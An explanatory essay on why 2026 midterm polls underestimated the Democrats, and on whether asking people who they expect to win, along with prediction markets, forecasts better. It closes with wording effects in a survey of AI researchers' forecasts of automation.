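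He also checked whether his polls had missed people who switched sides. In his final poll, 9% of Trump's 2024 voters who said they would definitely vote backed the Democrats, compared with 7% in The Voter Poll. Among people who had not voted in 2024, the Democrats led by 70% to 22% in his poll and 71% to 25% in The Voter Poll.

This is fairly strong evidence that his sample was not short of Democrats, but weaker evidence about other pollsters, whose samples may have been worse. The Voter Poll is also a survey, so people who avoid all surveys would be missing from both sides of the comparison.

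#### Turnout models and past-vote weighting

Morris concludes that turnout models caused most of the miss, and that the models that relied most on voting history seem to have done worst. These models give a low turnout score to people who skipped the last election, and in 2026 those people favoured the Democrats by a wide margin.

The size of the miss fits this explanation. In the table below, the 2026 votes come from The Voter Poll. The first electorate favored Harris by five points in 2024, like the one that turned out in 2026. The second favored Trump by 1.5 points, like the 2024 electorate. The 10% who had voted for neither is an assumption needed for the calculation.

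| Vote in 2024 | Vote in 2026 (Democrat–Republican) | Share of 2026-style electorate | Share of 2024-style electorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris | 97–2 | 47.5% | 44.25% |
| Trump | 7–91 | 42.5% | 45.75% |
| Neither | 71–25 | 10% | 10% |
| **Democratic lead** | | **14.0 points** | **8.2 points** |

A pollster who recorded everyone's choice correctly but expected the 2024 electorate to return would have reported a lead of about eight points instead of 14. That error of about six points is slightly larger than the polls' entire miss.

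Pollsters could have got the electorate wrong in two ways. Some may have used a likely-voter model that dropped too many Democrats. Others may have chosen the right likely voters, then weighted them to match the 2024 result, which would have restored the influence Trump's voters lost by staying home. Either mistake would produce the same published lead. Telling them apart would require pollsters to release their results before and after each step.

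The evidence counts more against how some pollsters may have used past votes than against the method itself. Morris also weighted by past vote, but he applied the weights to all adults before looking at who would vote. His final poll had the Democrats ahead by 12 points, closer to the result than the average. Morris and Nir (2026), in *How the polls underestimated the Democrats*, also blame likely-voter models for most of the error and defend past-vote weighting. Morris has a stake in the question because he uses the method, but his result shows that a poll can use it and still come close.

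Weighting by party may also have contributed. *Data Lab* (2026), from Morris's newsletter Strength In Numbers, explains that his polls took their target for party support from a three-year average of Pew's figures. Such an average lags when people are switching parties. If the Democrats gain three points in a year and keep them, the average will show only about one point of that gain at the end of the year. In Morris's earlier test, changing the party target moved the Democrats' lead by up to two points, so the lag could explain part of the miss but probably not most of it.

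#### Did fixing the last error cause this one?

Polls understated Trump's support in three presidential elections, so pollsters had good reason to look for Republicans their samples had missed. Neal Rothschild cites a Pew Research Center analysis finding that nearly 70% of national polls in 2024 were weighted by party or past vote. Pew added past-vote weighting to its own polls the following year.

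Some people warned of this problem in advance. Morris wrote in September 2026 that weighting might be causing polls to underestimate the Democrats. In October, the *Washington Post* warned that polls matched to the 2024 electorate would underestimate the Democrats if many Trump voters stayed at home.

The problem these corrections addressed had also appeared only in presidential years. Polls had been nearly unbiased in the 2018 and 2022 midterms, so a correction based on 2024 could easily have been too strong for 2026. However, political weighting was already common in 2024, when polls still leaned towards the Democrats. The same kind of weighting was therefore followed by errors in opposite directions, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

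In both years, pollsters made the more basic mistake of expecting the electorate to be too much like the previous one. In 2024 this hid new Republican voters, and in 2026 it apparently hid a fall in turnout among Trump's supporters. Correcting for the previous error probably made the 2026 mistake worse, because past-vote weights and models based on voting history both tie a poll to earlier elections. Nobody can say how much worse without results from many pollsters before and after weighting.

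The best way to predict turnout also seems to have changed. In 2024, AAPOR found that pollsters who used voting records or detailed models were more accurate than those who relied on people's statements about whether they would vote. In 2026, Morris got a better estimate from people who said they would definitely vote than from models that relied on voting history.

The objection to the Xbox study is more serious for 2026 than for 2012. In 2012, the change in who answered polls was a poor guide to who would vote, and correcting for it made the polls more accurate. In 2026, Democrats were keener both to answer polls and to vote, so pollsters who treated all of that enthusiasm as a flaw in the sample would have removed part of the Democrats' real advantage. When one side answers more often during a campaign, pollsters can't be sure whether its supporters will also vote more often.

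## Is it better to ask people what they expect to happen?

Pollsters who ask people how they will vote must then use weights and likely-voter models to adjust for the people they missed and those who won't vote. With an expectation question, they instead ask people who they think will win. Shepard (2026) points out in *Majority of Americans Expect Democrats to Win Control of House* that survey researchers usually avoid asking ordinary people to act as pundits. Yet in many elections, people's guesses about the winner have predicted the result better than their own voting plans.

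### A small poll inside each answer

When people are asked who will win, they can draw on their own voting plans and on what they know about relatives, colleagues and friends, including people who would never answer a poll. *Forecasting Elections* (Rothschild and Wolfers, 2016) models each respondent as if they had polled some friends and named the candidate who was ahead among them. The answers in the paper's data were about as informative as if each respondent had polled 20 friends.

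In a simplified version of the model, the friends are a random sample of voters. If a candidate has a share v of the vote and each respondent knows how m people will vote, then

share who expect the candidate to win = Φ( (v − 0.5) × √m / 0.5 )

Here Φ is the normal distribution function, which gives the probability that a bell-curve variable falls below a given value. With 52% of the vote and 20 friends, the number in brackets is 0.18 and the result is 57%. A 52 to 48 lead in votes therefore becomes a 57 to 43 lead in expectations, which is much easier to detect. In a random sample of 400 people, the trailing candidate would come out ahead about 21% of the time on the question about people's own votes, but less than 1% of the time on the expectation question. An ordinary poll would need about 5,000 interviews to do as well, so each expectation answer gives as much information as about 13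 ordinary ones. The figure is below 20 because respondents say only who is ahead among their friends, not by how much.

The formula also works in reverse. If 70% of people expect a candidate to win, the model implies that the candidate has about 56% of the vote. The 70% is not the candidate's vote share or chance of winning.

Rothschild and Wolfers tested this with data from the American National Election Studies, which had asked people since 1952 which presidential candidate would win their state. In 345 state contests up to 2008, the candidate most respondents expected to win did so 81% of the time, while the candidate most of them planned to vote for won 69% of the time. These were different candidates in 77 contests, and the one respondents expected to win did so in 60 of those.

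Many of the state samples were very small, and extra information from each respondent helps most in small samples. But expectation questions have also done well against full-sized national polls. Over the last 100 days of the seven presidential campaigns from 1988 to 2012, forecasts based on expectations had less than half the average error of polls of voting intentions. Murr, Stegmaier and Lewis-Beck, in *Vote Expectations Versus Vote Intentions*, compared one model based on expectations with seven based on intentions for British general elections. The expectation model was better at predicting both the winning party and the parties' shares of seats.

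### Asking about friends and acquaintances

When people predict who will win an election, they may be thinking of their friends, but they may also be repeating a headline. Pollsters can avoid this with a social-circle question, in which they ask respondents what percentage of their social contacts will vote for each candidate. They then average the answers.

Galesic, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2018), in *Asking about social circles improves election predictions*, tested this in the 2016 American and 2017 French presidential elections. In both, the social-circle question gave better predictions than the question about people's own votes. In the United States, it more accurately predicted how the vote would divide among the candidates. It also helped predict individuals' behaviour, including some last-minute changes in how they planned to vote, perhaps because people tend to move towards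 the views of those around them.

Asking people about their social circles again predicted results better than asking about their own votes in the Dutch election of 2017 and the Swedish election of 2018, according to *Asking about Social Circles Improves Election Predictions Even with Many Political Parties* (Bruine de Bruin, Galesic and colleagues, 2022). Both countries have many parties, which could have made the question harder to answer because people had more to keep track of.

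The result in 2020 was more mixed. Galesic (2020), writing before the final count, reported that the social-circle question and a question about who would win the respondent's state had both largely outperformed the traditional question and an average of polls. But the state-level results from both questions pointed to a narrow Electoral College victory for Donald Trump, and Joe Biden won. The poll had too few people in each state for good state forecasts. Although both questions pointed to the wrong winner, their average error across states still seemed to be lower than that of the traditional question.

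How much the question adds depends on whom people know, and it would add nothing if everyone's friends voted exactly as they did. Sociable people also count more, because more people report on them. Suppose voters are evenly split between two candidates and mix at random, but one candidate's supporters have 30 contacts each and the other's have 20. The first candidate's supporters will make up 60% of the contacts people report on. Real differences are probably much smaller, but they would still bias the result.

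### When most people expect the wrong result

The friend-polling model assumes that respondents bring separate information, so that their mistakes cancel. But respondents also read the same news, so they can make the same mistakes. If coverage makes a candidate with 49% of the vote appear to have 52%, the model implies that about 57% of respondents will expect that candidate to win.

Asking people what they expected would have pointed to the wrong winner in Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. Lord Ashcroft, a Conservative peer who commissions polls, surveyed more than 12,000 people after they had voted. Seven in ten expected Remain to win, including 54% of Leave voters, but Leave won with 52%. Leave was slightly ahead in the country and presumably further ahead among Leave voters' friends, so if Leave voters had judged by the people they knew, most would probably have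 expected to win. They seem to have trusted the polls, the betting odds and the commentators more than their own acquaintances.

A CNN poll in late October 2016 found that 68% expected Hillary Clinton to beat Trump. She lost the Electoral College but won more votes nationally, so people may have been right about the popular vote. Polls in several decisive states had also wrongly shown her ahead. Asking people what they expect cannot correct a polling error if they base their expectations on the polls.

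#### Partisans expect their own side to win

Pew asked 5,062 adults in late September and early October 2026 which party would control each chamber of Congress after the midterms. Shepard reports that 80% of Democrats and people who lean Democratic expected their party to win the House of Representatives, compared with 30% of Republicans and people who lean Republican. For the Senate, the figures were 71% and 22%.

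Both wishful thinking and the friend-polling model could produce gaps of about 50 points. If the parties are equal in size and about 57.5% of each person's circle share their party, the model predicts that 75% of each side will expect to win. People could be reporting accurately on the voters they know, without realising that their friends are slightly unrepresentative. The Pew figures are consistent with either explanation.

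These partisan leanings largely cancel when the answers are added up, which makes the expectation question less sensitive to who is missing from the sample. Suppose a race is tied but 55% of a sample are Democrats. A poll of people's own votes will put the Democrat on 55%, an error of five points. In the example above, 75% of the Democrats and 25% of the Republicans expect the Democrat to win, or 52.5% of this sample. That converts to a vote share of just under 51%, an error of less than one point. Rothschild and Wolfers also found that expectations could produce accurate forecasts from extremely skewed samples.

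### The trader who polled the neighbours

In 2024 a French trader known as Théo bet tens of millions of dollars on Trump through Polymarket, a website for betting on events with cryptocurrency. His story appeared in the *Wall Street Journal* the day after the vote, in *How the Trump whale correctly called the election* (Osipovich, 2024). Théo believed that polls were missing "shy" Trump voters, who did not want to admit whom they supported. He thought pollsters should ask people how they expected their neighbours to vote, since people need not be embarrassed about a neighbour's choice.

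Théo hired YouGov to put this question to voters. According to an article reposted by the website Grey Swan Fraternity, he had already bet $30 million on Trump by then and raised his stake to $80 million after seeing the results at the end of October. *Polling by asking people about their neighbors* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, quotes messages he sent to a reporter before the election, in which he predicted that Trump would win 49% or 50% of all votes cast and six of the seven swing states. Trump won just under 50% of the vote and all seven states. IESE Insight, a business school's magazine, puts Théo's profit at about $85 million.

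This is weak evidence for the method. Suppose a good method predicts the winner in 80% of close elections and a worthless one in 50%. Someone who gave the neighbour question an even chance of being a good method should raise that to only 62% after one success (0.8 divided by 1.3). Théo also kept the survey results private, so nobody else can check how closely they matched the vote. He had made a large bet before he saw them. Far fewer people would have heard of his method if Kamala Harris had won. A trader who had bet on the social-circle results for the Electoral College in 2020 would have lost.

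Even if the neighbour question did work in 2024, it may not have worked for Théo's reason. It could pick up Trump supporters who lie to pollsters, but also those who never answer, as long as some of their neighbours do. The 2024 evidence discussed earlier suggests that missing respondents and changes in turnout were a bigger problem than people hiding their vote. A weakness of the question is that many people know little about their neighbours' politics and may go by yard signs or the area's reputation.

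### Expectations in the 2026 midterms

The public was right about the House in 2026 but divided about the Senate. In the Pew survey, 55% expected the Democrats to win the House and 40% expected the Republicans to keep it. For the Senate, 48% expected a Republican majority and 46% a Democratic one, a difference that could be chance. The Democrats won both chambers. Fewer people had expected this earlier in the campaign. Verasight's *Half think Republicans will win the most Senate seats in 2026* gave the Republicans a 51% to 42% lead in expectations in September 2025, and in a February 2026 poll of voters by Napolitan News (2026) the lead was 49% to 33%. The questions and samples differed, so the exact changes mean little.

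Control of the Senate is a hard test of the friend-polling idea because it depended on a few states, and someone in California learns almost nothing about Iowa by talking to friends. Most of Rothschild and Wolfers's evidence came from asking people about their own state, where their friends could vote.

#### How the prediction markets did

Prediction markets also collect expectations, but from people who lose money when they are wrong. Traders buy and sell contracts that typically pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 76 cents implies a chance of about 76%. Traders with more money influence the price more. Reuters' *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026) reports that people bet more than $1.48 billion on the midterms.

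The table compares the final chances of Democratic control on the two largest markets with those from statistical forecasts. Most of the figures come from *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris, 2026), and the Senate figures for VoteHub and Decision Desk HQ come from *Final Polls Reveal Democrats’ Chances of Flipping the Senate* (Stevenson, 2026).

| Source | House | Senate |
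|---|---|---|
| Polymarket (market) | 94.5% | 76% |
| Kalshi (market) | 94% | 75.5% |
| FiftyPlusOne | 98% | 79% |
| Silver Bulletin | 96% | 82% |
| VoteHub | 89% | 68% |
| Decision Desk HQ | 84% | 65% |

The markets were in the middle. Two results are too few to rank them reliably, because a reckless forecaster who put both chances at 100% would have come first. Individual races provide a better test. Both markets implied a 70% chance of a Republican win in South Carolina's Senate race, according to Reuters' *Democrat Andrews’ South Carolina midterm victory defies prediction markets odds* (2026), but the Democrat won. That alone does not make the price wrong, since candidates with a 70% chance should lose three times in ten. A source told Reuters that Polymarket's election forecasts were about 98% accurate, but that figure is not very informative either if most of the races were one-sided.

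Researchers often judge forecasts by the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if it comes true and 0.49 if it does not, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compared forecasts for 16 races on the day before the election. Its "Superforecasters", people it selects for their past accuracy, averaged 0.086, and Polymarket averaged 0.101. Alaska was still undecided, but the Superforecasters were ahead whichever way it went. However, Good Judgment sells the Superforecasters' forecasts. The difference is also small, since one miss at 70% adds 0.031 to an average over 16 races, about twice the gap.

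The *New York Times* compared forecasts over a longer period. Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) quotes its finding that for most of the campaign, markets did no better than forecasts based on polls and other indicators. The markets did better close to election day, when the polls were getting out of date. Morris (2026), in *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster*, adds that his model beat the markets on individual races until the final days. Morris has an obvious interest in the comparison, but the *Times* did the analysis.

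This pattern is consistent with traders relying heavily on polls and forecasts, then adding late news not yet included in the models. In 2024, market prices favoured Trump more than the polls did, and that success led some people to see markets as a replacement for polling. But several elections in 2026 before the midterms surprised traders, including ones in Brazil, Serbia and Wisconsin, according to the *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026).

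### Experts' forecasts depend on the question too

Expectation questions can also suffer from the wording effects found in opinion questions. The clearest case comes from people forecasting developments in their own field. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading artificial intelligence conferences. Some of the researchers estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when machines could be built to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

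An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but in all three waves of the survey it was decades later. The table shows the year by which the combined forecast gave each a 50% chance.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
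| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The dates are now mainly of historical interest, but the gap is striking. Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random and, in both, told people to consider what would be feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it. This rules out some obvious explanations for the gap.

One possible cause is that the question about occupations followed questions about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon. Respondents also had to name an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. This may have brought difficult cases to mind, whereas "every task" is abstract enough for people to think mainly about general progress. Zaller and Feldman described the same process for political opinions, but Grace and colleagues' data do not show whether this explanation is correct.

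The answer format also affected the forecasts. Some researchers gave the number of years until the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Others gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 and 50 years. Both formats measure the same forecast, but the second group tended to predict later dates. Grace and colleagues combined both sets of answers, so their headline dates depend partly on how many people answered in each format.

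Knowing a lot about a subject evidently does not guarantee a settled forecast. The researchers also lacked an advantage that voters have in an election, because asking 20 friends what they plan to do does not reveal when a technology will arrive. The change between surveys is more informative than any single date. From 2022 to 2023, the forecast moved 13 years earlier for tasks and 48 years earlier for occupations, so the answers to both questions shifted in the same direction, though the dates still differed by decades.
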